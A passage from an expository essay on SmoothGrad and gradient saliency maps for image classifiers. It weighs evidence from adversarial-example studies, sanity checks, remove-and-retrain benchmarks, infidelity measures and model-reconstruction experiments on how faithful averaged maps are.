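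The ratio can't show whether the variation matters to a network. Suppose, for example, that four features always have equal values in the data, and each training run produces a network that uses just one of them, picked by chance. The gradients are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and each correctly describes its network. Over many runs the mean is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the ratio is 0.58, almost the same as for the ResNet18 gradients in the table. The mean shows that all four features carry the information, but it describes none of the networks. If someone corrupts the first feature, only the networks that use it fail.

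Real networks may differ partly in this way. After looking through many maps, Woerl and colleagues had the impression that the networks focused on different features of the same class, and that the maps also contained varying amounts of background noise.

### Small changes that alter predictions

A more direct test is to change the pixels as the gradient indicates and see what happens. If every input value moves by δ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by approximately

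δ · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the derivative for value i. Suppose a 299-by-299 colour image has derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 in random order, so that its gradient map is pure speckle. Changing every value by 1/255, one brightness level, in the indicated direction raises the score by about 10.5. Changes of the same size in random directions typically alter it by only 0.02. Speckle like this hardly matters under random noise, but it matters a great deal under a coordinated change.

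Trained networks are vulnerable to coordinated changes to their inputs. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, attacked ordinary image classifiers with small changes found by following the gradient of the training loss over many steps. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 1.6% on Imagenette and from 90.9% to 4.8% on CIFAR-10.

SmoothGrad can hide this weakness, but it doesn't always. If the score in the speckle example is linear, averaging leaves the speckle unchanged, as with the chessboard. But suppose that each of the 268,203 input values adds a tiny wave to the score, with height 0.0001 and angular frequency 400, and that every wave is at its steepest point for this image. Changing each value by one brightness level in the right direction takes every wave to its crest and raises the score by 27. With σ = 0.15, random noise typically changes the score by 0.04,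 and the exact averaged gradient is practically zero. Ripples that look negligible for one feature, as in the earlier examples, can decide a prediction when many features have them.

The success of the attacks doesn't show which of these cases is closer to a real network. One could test this by attacking the network along both the raw and the averaged gradient. If both attacks worked about equally well, averaging would have hidden little of the sensitivity.

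### Useful features or interference

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the sensitivity comes from patterns that help classify images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if small deliberate changes to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a dog's ears over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

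Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such patterns:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image almost imperceptibly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a fresh network on this set and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

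The new training set looks mislabelled throughout to a person, yet the second network, trained on it, classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in real photographs. If they were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful from them.

This is strong evidence about adversarial changes as a whole, but weaker about gradient maps. It doesn't show that every bright dot belongs to a useful pattern, or that the useful patterns lie in what SmoothGrad removes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples have no useful features. A sharper test would repeat the experiment with alterations that follow only the difference between the raw and the averaged gradient. If the second network still learned to classify ordinary images, SmoothGrad would be discarding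 features that networks can use.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of this work, accepts that the features are more than overfitting. It suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight is too coarse, or because people can't grasp patterns spread across a whole image. If so, a map's looking random to a person is poor evidence that it is random for the network.

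Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. A network can represent more features than it has units if the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can then slightly activate many unrelated features so that their overlaps add up. For example, 100 features, each with an activation of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05 with a feature absent from the image, together add 0.5 to that feature's activation. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise.

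Gorton and Lewis found that toy networks that had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples when they had more superposition. Training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In ResNet18, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it to test its effect on vulnerability, so the evidence for real networks is weaker.

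If they are right, the sensitivity is a by-product of how the network stores its features. Changing the right pixels still changes the prediction, though, and an explanation of that change has to include those pixels. Tracing a fluctuation to the architecture or to training therefore doesn't settle whether it matters to the network.

### Changing the network instead of the map

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both readable and faithful unless training changes. Smilkov and colleagues had already tried one such change, adding random noise to the training images, and found that it also made the maps cleaner, both for MNIST digits and for Inception. They got the most coherent maps by combining noisy training with SmoothGrad. But they judged the maps by eye, and Mehrpanah and colleagues later measured almost no effect of training noise on the fine detail of gradient maps.

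Adversarial training uses the most damaging small changes instead of random ones. Bhusal and colleagues combined it with a smoothing step inside the network. After the first block of layers, a Gaussian filter blurs each internal feature map, a learned layer mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the original maps. They compared the plain gradients of three kinds of network:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
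|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Rating for sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating for trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who looked at maps for CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. When they saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the map from adversarial training with smoothing as the easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the one from ordinary training.

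Gradients that highlight what a person would consider relevant are called perceptually aligned. The study shows that training can make gradients more perceptually aligned, but it does not show that the clearer maps are more faithful. Every map in the study is the exact gradient of its own network. The students found the ordinary networks' maps too noisy, but those maps may accurately describe networks that respond to scattered pixels. The networks whose maps the students trusted more were much harder to fool, but they also made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images.

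Adversarial training reduced both the speckle and the vulnerability. We would expect this if part of the speckle reflects real sensitivity, but adversarial training also changes many other things about a network.

Its effect on stability was mixed. Gaussian noise in the input changed the maps less than before, but a second measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the class scores, got worse. For plain gradients on Fashion MNIST, this ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing lowered it to 11.77. A robust network's scores change little under small changes to the input, so the ratio can rise even when the map has become steadier.

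### Averaging over perturbed weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, in *NoiseGrad*, leave the input alone and add noise to the trained network's weights. They multiply each weight by a random factor with mean 1, compute the gradient, and average over several such networks:

NG(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ ∇f(x; W · ηⱼ)

Here W is the trained weights, ηⱼ is the random factors in network j, and M is the number of networks. The recommended noise level reduces the network's accuracy margin over chance by 5%. A network with 90% accuracy on ten equally common classes would fall to 86%.

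In the two-unit network at (1, 0.9), varying every weight by 10% gives an average gradient of (1.41, 4.50), close to SmoothGrad's (1.48, 4.52) at σ = 0.1. Changing the weights moves the line where the second unit switches off, and in 23% of the perturbed networks the line moves past the fixed input.

NoiseGrad averages gradients over copies of the network whose weights have been multiplied by random factors. This gives the gradient of the copies' average score, which may differ from the original network's gradient. The copies also differ from retrained networks. If a network uses only the first of four identical features, its weights for the other three are zero and stay zero in every copy, so NoiseGrad gives (1, 0, 0, 0), while averaging over retrained networks gives 0.25 for every feature.

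Bykov and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits placed on random photographs, so the background contained no information about the class. Their localization score measures how well the brightest pixels match the digit. They also tested FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the input and the weights.

| Method | Localization | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 |
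| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 |

The averaged gradients match the digit much better than the plain gradient does, but they are only slightly more faithful to the network. If the trained network still responds to the background, a map that omits this response describes the network less accurately, even though it locates the digit better.

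### The question each gradient answers

All of these gradients can be correct at once, because they answer different questions:

| Gradient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Which tiny changes to this image would alter this network's score? |
| SmoothGrad | What is the average slope of this network's score across noisy versions of the image? |
| NoiseGrad | Which tiny changes would alter the average score of slightly perturbed versions of the network? |
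| Average over retrained networks | Which tiny changes would alter the average score of networks trained in this way? |
| Plain gradient after adversarial training | Which tiny changes would alter the new network's score? |

Someone investigating why an imperceptible change flipped a prediction needs the plain gradient, including its speckle. Gradients averaged over retrained networks are more useful to a researcher who wants to learn about a disease.

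## Tests of averaged maps against the original model's behaviour

Among tests that don't judge saliency maps by how they look, SmoothGrad passes one easily, does worse than random guessing in another, and beats the plain gradient in a third. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks give conflicting answers about which explanation method is most faithful. The results differ partly because the tests examine different models. Users want to know how the original network behaves on ordinary images, but most tests randomize the network, replace it with a newly trained one, or run it on images unlike any it was trained on.

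### Randomizing weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the saliency maps changed. They randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps from the output towards the input, adding one block of layers each time, and compared each new map with the original. If a method gives the same map for a trained and a random network, the map can't show anything the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation failed this test, although Smilkov and colleagues had found its maps the sharpest.

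SmoothGrad passes the test of randomizing the model's weights. However, Mucsányi and colleagues point out that as the weights become random, its maps come to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than noise. An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and it involves no trained model.

Adebayo and colleagues explain such edges with a network that has one random filter, followed by ReLU units whose outputs are added up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern of active units changes. Take a row of pixels and a filter that computes −1 times the left neighbour, plus 0.2 times the pixel itself, plus 1 times the right neighbour. These are the exact gradients where a long bright area meets a long dark one:

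| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.90 | −0.61 | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Both maps mark the edge even though the filter's weights are arbitrary, and averaging over noise doesn't remove the edge. An outline of a bird in a SmoothGrad map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

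Most uses of a map require it to pass the test, but passing is easy. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because any change to the weights would give an unrelated map. A correct map with its sign reversed, or with its pixels shuffled in a way that depends on the weights, would also pass. For SmoothGrad, the main limitation is that randomizing f also randomizes the smoothed model f_σ. The map changes whether or not f_σ resembled f, so the test can't detect an explanation gap.

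*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomizing from the top down also has problems. After the first few steps, the lower layers still have their trained weights. Suppose that one unit in these layers responds to the bird with an activation of 10 and another responds to the grass with 0.1. If the random weights above them are of similar size, the bird typically contributes about 100 times as much to the new score as the grass. A correct explanation of the half-random network's score should then still highlight the bird, so a method's failure to highlight it at this stage shouldn't count in the method's favour.

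For the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks on them to over 95% training accuracy. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The SmoothGrad maps differed substantially, as did the plain gradient maps.

That result needs a control, because maps can also change substantially when the labels stay the same. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 ResNet18 networks on identical data, and the networks' gradient maps differed more than they agreed. Comparing two networks trained on the true labels from different starting weights would show how much of the change under shuffled labels comes from the labels.

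### Removing pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. The deletion scores in the earlier section on noise levels do this with the original network. But replacing many pixels with grey produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the network may fail for that reason alone.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

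Their benchmark, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", builds on this comparison:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with a trained ResNet-50.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their test accuracy.

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random. The benchmark used ImageNet and data sets of food and bird photographs, with each averaged map computed from 15 noisy copies of the image.

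Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, at every level of removal and on all three data sets. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and when applied to plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, it did worse than a single unaveraged map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random, whichever method they were applied to.

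Part of SmoothGrad's poor result may come from how the pixels were ranked. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient, without averaging, raised its result slightly above that of the random ranking. Squaring doesn't change an order based on absolute values, so they presumably ranked pixels by signed value. Ranking by signed value puts pixels with strongly negative derivatives last, as in the insertion and deletion comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues.

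Ranking pixels by the square of the SmoothGrad average would separate the effect of the sign from the effect of averaging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared this way, but cites the ROAR study, where squaring comes before averaging. The order can change the result. For |x| at 0, squaring first gives 1 and squaring last gives 0.

Another possible cause is the number of noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues infer from the similar results of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared that the average gradient is often small compared with the fluctuations around it. Suppose the fluctuations at a pixel are ten times as large as the average. With 15 copies, the typical sampling error is then 2.6 times the average, so the SmoothGrad map is mostly sampling error. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average would take 10,000 copies.

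VarGrad's success is evidence against the view that the fluctuations are meaningless. VarGrad discards the average gradient, which is all that SmoothGrad keeps. If the variation that is left were unrelated to the image content, VarGrad would be unlikely to identify pixels whose removal damages classification. This doesn't mean that each fluctuation matters, since VarGrad uses only their overall size at each pixel.

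### Information in the data and reliance of the model

ROAR tests a new network, which may solve the task differently from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they say, the pixels may have been uninformative or redundant.

Redundant features can make ROAR score a map that is wrong about the original network above one that is exactly right. For example, 12 features of pure noise can be added to the earlier network, which uses only the first of four identical features. The network's exact gradient ranks the first feature highest and is zero for the other 15. Removing the four top-ranked features, with ties broken at random, removes all four copies in only one of 455 possible cases. In every other case, a retrained network uses a remaining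 copy and loses no accuracy. The map averaged over many retrained networks ranks all four copies highest, and removing them reduces accuracy to chance, so ROAR gives this map the better score.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR show a similar problem. Only four of the 16 features contained information about the label, but every feature also contained a multiple of the same random noise. They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a false sign that those features were informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed high until all 12 were gone.

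The fall without retraining at least partly reflected the original model's use of the uninformative features. If one feature is the signal plus a disturbance and another is only the disturbance, subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. A least-squares model makes such subtractions wherever they help. Setting an uninformative feature to its average brings the disturbance back, so the original model's predictions get worse. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance with the features that remain. ROAR correctly shows that the data allow the label to be predicted without the removed features, but a map meant to describe the original model should still include them.

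Retraining also gives the new network information that wasn't in the pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which uses ROAR itself, warns that the positions of the missing pixels are an additional cue. With a linear classifier, for example, the gradient for a class is the same for every image, and so is the SmoothGrad map. If each map explains the image's own class, removing the top half of the pixels leaves the same pattern of grey pixels in every image of that class. A retrained network can recognise the class from this pattern alone, so accuracy could rise to 100% even though the maps are perfectly faithful. Random removal leaves no such cue, which may help to explain how real explanations can do worse than a random ranking.

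The shape of the removed area also matters. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. A network can infer an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but not the middle of a large gap. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from removing compact regions rather than from correctly identifying the pixels the network relies on. The study's controls, a random ranking and an edge filter, remove scattered or thin regions. Removing a compact blob from the centre of every image, where photographs often show their subject, would be a useful further control.

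### Predicting the response to a change

The best case for SmoothGrad comes from a test that doesn't retrain anything. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, by Yeh and colleagues, treats a map as a set of predictions. If I is a change to the input and e(x) is the map, the map predicts that subtracting I lowers the score by I · e(x). Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

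INFD = E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The measure averages over a chosen set of random changes to the image, and lower values are better. It uses the original network, but some of the altered images may look unnatural.

Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed explanation is less sensitive to changes in the input than unsmoothed explanations of nearby inputs are on average. Under certain assumptions, smoothing also makes the explanation more faithful, as measured by lower infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) contrasts this theorem with Bansal and colleagues' finding that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness.

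Both can be right, and a short argument shows what decides between them. Write Δ(x) for the true response f(x) − f(x − I), and consider the plain gradients at all noisy copies of x. Each makes some error in predicting the response at its own copy. The average gradient predicts the average response at least as well, because squaring the average of several errors never gives more than averaging their squares. The response at x itself may differ from that average. Adding this difference gives

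√INFD(averaged map at x) ≤ √(mean INFD of plain gradients at the copies) + √E[(Δ(x) − mean Δ at the copies)²]

Smoothing therefore helps if the gradient varies a lot between nearby inputs but the network's response to the tested changes barely does. For a score with a fine ripple, this condition holds for large changes but not for tiny ones. The bound compares the averaged map with plain gradients at the noisy copies, so the plain gradient at x can still be more accurate than the averaged map.

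### When the test uses SmoothGrad's own noise

The choice of changes can even decide the result in advance. If I is Gaussian noise with the same σ as in SmoothGrad, the map with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit to the noisy scores, which equals the exact averaged gradient, as in the comparison with LIME. For any other map w, the infidelity is higher by σ² · ‖w − ∇f_σ(x)‖². Apart from sampling error, no explanation that assigns one number to each feature can beat SmoothGrad in this version of the test, so a win for SmoothGrad would only confirm the mathematics.

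The earlier example 0.5x₁ + 10·max(0, x₂ − 0.3) shows how much depends on this choice. At the origin, the plain gradient was (0.5, 0) and the averaged gradient with σ = 0.2 was (0.5, 0.67). Both are right about x₁, so the table changes only x₂:

| Change to x₂ | Infidelity, plain gradient | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 up or down | 0 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
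| 0.5 down | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 up or down | 24.5 | 20.3 |

SmoothGrad predicts the model's output more accurately than the plain gradient for large changes in both directions and for the noise it averages over, where its advantage is guaranteed. The plain gradient is exact for small changes and for large changes that only lower the feature, such as blacking out pixels. A test that darkens parts of an image can therefore rank the two methods differently from a test that adds noise.

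In this example, SmoothGrad's predictions are poor even where they are more accurate than the plain gradient's. With Gaussian noise, its squared error is only about a fifth lower, because no straight line fits a score that is flat on one side of a threshold and steep on the other.

### Infidelity on three trained networks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, measured infidelity on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They altered square patches using random values drawn uniformly from the whole pixel range and left the rest of each photograph alone, so the changes don't resemble SmoothGrad's noise. They also rescaled every map to fit the model's responses as well as possible, so the results reflect a map's direction and not its overall size.

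The tests also used faithfulness correlation and monotonicity correlation. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between a map's total over a set of patches and the fall in the model's score when those patches are turned grey. For monotonicity correlation, the input values are sorted by importance and replaced one group at a time with random values. The result is the rank correlation between each group's importance and the average squared change in the score. Higher is better for both. VGG11 is an older convolutional network, and PVT is a transformer.

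| Measure | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | ResNet50 | 83.3 | 66.9 |
| Infidelity | VGG11 | 100.1 | 52.0 |
| Infidelity | PVT | 8.91 | 8.80 |
| Faithfulness correlation | ResNet50 | 0.241 | 0.331 |
| Faithfulness correlation | VGG11 | 0.457 | 0.513 |
| Faithfulness correlation | PVT | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| Monotonicity correlation | ResNet50 | 0.275 | 0.364 |
| Monotonicity correlation | VGG11 | 0.316 | 0.385 |
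| Monotonicity correlation | PVT | 0.185 | 0.280 |

Infidelity varies greatly between photographs, with standard deviations of 68 and 58 for the two ResNet50 values. Over 1,000 photographs, however, the difference between the averages is about six times its standard error on ResNet50 and about 12 times on VGG11. On PVT it is about a third of its standard error, so there is no sign of an improvement in infidelity. These estimates treat the two sets of results as independent, which overstates the standard errors if both methods tend to have high infidelity on the same photographs.

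This is good evidence that averaging helps a map predict the original network's response to large local changes, at least in the two convolutional networks. SmoothGrad had no built-in advantage, because the test changed patches of the image, whereas SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to all of it. Satkiewicz and colleagues had no reason to favour SmoothGrad, since they were proposing a competing method. The results don't cover small changes, and the patched photographs are unusual inputs for the networks.

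The accuracy of the predictions in absolute terms is less clear. A blank map, which predicts no change at all, would be a helpful reference. If the rescaling is optimal for each photograph, no method can do worse than a blank map, because any map can be made blank by rescaling it by zero. A blank map would then have an infidelity of at least about 83 on ResNet50, and SmoothGrad would account for at least a fifth of the squared changes in the score.

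The competing method, SoftPullback, does much better on this measure, with an infidelity of 6.0 on ResNet50, 16.3 on VGG11 and 6.3 on PVT. During the backward pass, Satkiewicz and colleagues replace each ReLU unit's on-off switch with the probability that the unit would be active if its weighted sum were slightly noisy. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged and, like the softplus method of Dombrowski and colleagues, approximates averaging over noise with a single backward pass.

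Adding SmoothGrad's input noise to SoftPullback had mixed effects. Infidelity rose to 8.1 on ResNet50, fell to 5.0 on PVT, and changed on VGG11 by no more than chance could explain. Averaging can evidently remove something useful from a map that already predicts large changes well. If it removed only meaningless noise, we would expect it to do no harm on any of the three models.

SmoothGrad maps were also more stable under small changes to the photograph. The largest change in the map, relative to the map's size, fell from 0.95 to 0.64 on ResNet50 and from 1.03 to 0.57 on PVT. A change of 0.64 is still large for an averaged map, though some of it may be sampling error if the second map used new noise.

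### Tests with a known answer

Another way to test an explanation is to build a task where we know what the network must be using. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images with more than one object, for example a digit and a geometric shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape. For the same image, a correct map highlights the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

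Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. The second result is surprising because Guided Backpropagation had failed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. The paper concludes that randomization test results depend on the data. In an ordinary photograph with one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps aren't necessarily wrong. With two objects, a method has to show which one the network uses.

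Satkiewicz and colleagues included SmoothGrad in a related test, called Focus. They assembled 1,000 mosaics from ImageNet photographs and measured how much of each map fell on the parts that show the class being explained:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | SoftPullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.746 |
| VGG11 | 0.544 | 0.562 | 0.614 |
| PVT | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.617 |

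If half of each mosaic shows the class, a random map would score about 0.5, so SmoothGrad's maps are only moderately concentrated on the right photographs. The improvement over the plain gradient is clearest on PVT, while on ResNet50 it could be due to chance. Infidelity, in contrast, improved clearly on ResNet50 and not at all on PVT. Averaging can therefore put more of the map on the right object without making the map better at predicting how the score responds, or the reverse.

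The correct answer in Focus is also less certain than in the task with digits and shapes. We know where the photographs of the class are in a mosaic, but a network trained on single photographs may respond to the photographs beside them. A map that showed this accurately would score lower, as it would for the boat classifier that relies on water.

### Limits on what any map can guarantee

A map that succeeds on a set of test cases may still predict the next change incorrectly. According to Sarpong and Commey, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This result covers feature-attribution methods in general, so it doesn't show that SmoothGrad is worse than its alternatives. Sarpong and Commey also report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below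 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

A simple example shows one such limit for SmoothGrad. Suppose the score is f(x) = x plus a narrow triangular spike at x = 0.5, 5 high and 0.002 wide at the base. At x = 0 with σ = 0.2, the spike changes the averaged gradient only from 1 to 1.005, because about one noisy copy in 5,700 lands on it. But raising x by 0.5 now raises the score by 5.5 instead of 0.5. Narrowing the spike without changing its height brings the averaged gradient arbitrarily close to 1. So unless something limits how abruptly the score can vary, even an exact SmoothGrad map puts no bound on how much one particular change to the input alters the score.

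The plain gradient at x = 0 doesn't reveal the spike either. A test can only show that a method works for the kinds of network and change it sampled. Infidelity measured on square patches, for example, is little evidence of how well a map predicts the model's response to a scratch or a change in lighting.

### Rebuilding a model from its maps

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, tried to copy a network from its SmoothGrad maps, because a company that publishes explanations might reveal its model. Copying should be hard if averaging destroys most of what gradients reveal about the network.

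In the two-unit network used throughout, the raw gradient is (1, 5) on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and (3, 3) on the other. The difference, (2, −2), gives the weights of the unit that switches off there, up to a sign. Milli and colleagues search for such jumps in the gradient along a line in input space, and prove that this recovers a certain class of two-layer ReLU networks exactly, with high probability. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of input features. SmoothGrad blurs the jumps, so the search wouldn't work directly on its maps.

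A more practical method for larger networks was to train a new network to match the original's predictions and gradients on a set of images, then measure its accuracy on 10,000 test images. A small convolutional network for MNIST needed 10 images to reach 95% accuracy with gradients and 1,000 with predictions alone. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 100 images with gradients did as well as 10,000 without. Gradients reduced the number of images needed about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18.

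Milli and colleagues found that replacing the raw gradients with SmoothGrad maps made practically no difference, even though each map averaged only 10 noisy copies of the input and the noise was strong. On CIFAR-10, σ equalled the standard deviation of the image data. On MNIST, they set it to 1,000 times the standard deviation because that gave the best-looking maps. They expect that still more noise would eventually hurt the results.

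At 1,000 times the standard deviation, the digit is not visible in a noisy copy, so the maps can't describe how the network responds near that digit. They can still help to rebuild the network, because they contain information about its weights. In the two-unit network, very strong noise activates each unit in half of the copies, so the averaged gradient approaches (0.5, 2.5) at every input, which is half the sum of the two units' contributions. A digit classifier's maps may similarly provide a rough template for each class. The new network could also learn from the original's predictions.

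The measure of success was accuracy on the task, not agreement with the original network's gradients. Two networks can both classify 95% of digits correctly yet respond very differently to small changes in the input. The experiment therefore shows that averaged gradients contain plenty of information about what a network has learned overall, but it does not show whether a single map is faithful to the network's behaviour near one image.

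In principle, exact averaged gradients at every input would determine the original score up to a constant. Gaussian noise shrinks each wave in the score by a known, finite factor, so multiplying by that factor would undo the smoothing. But at σ = 0.01, a wave with an angular frequency of 1,000 shrinks by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so any sampling or rounding error would overwhelm it.
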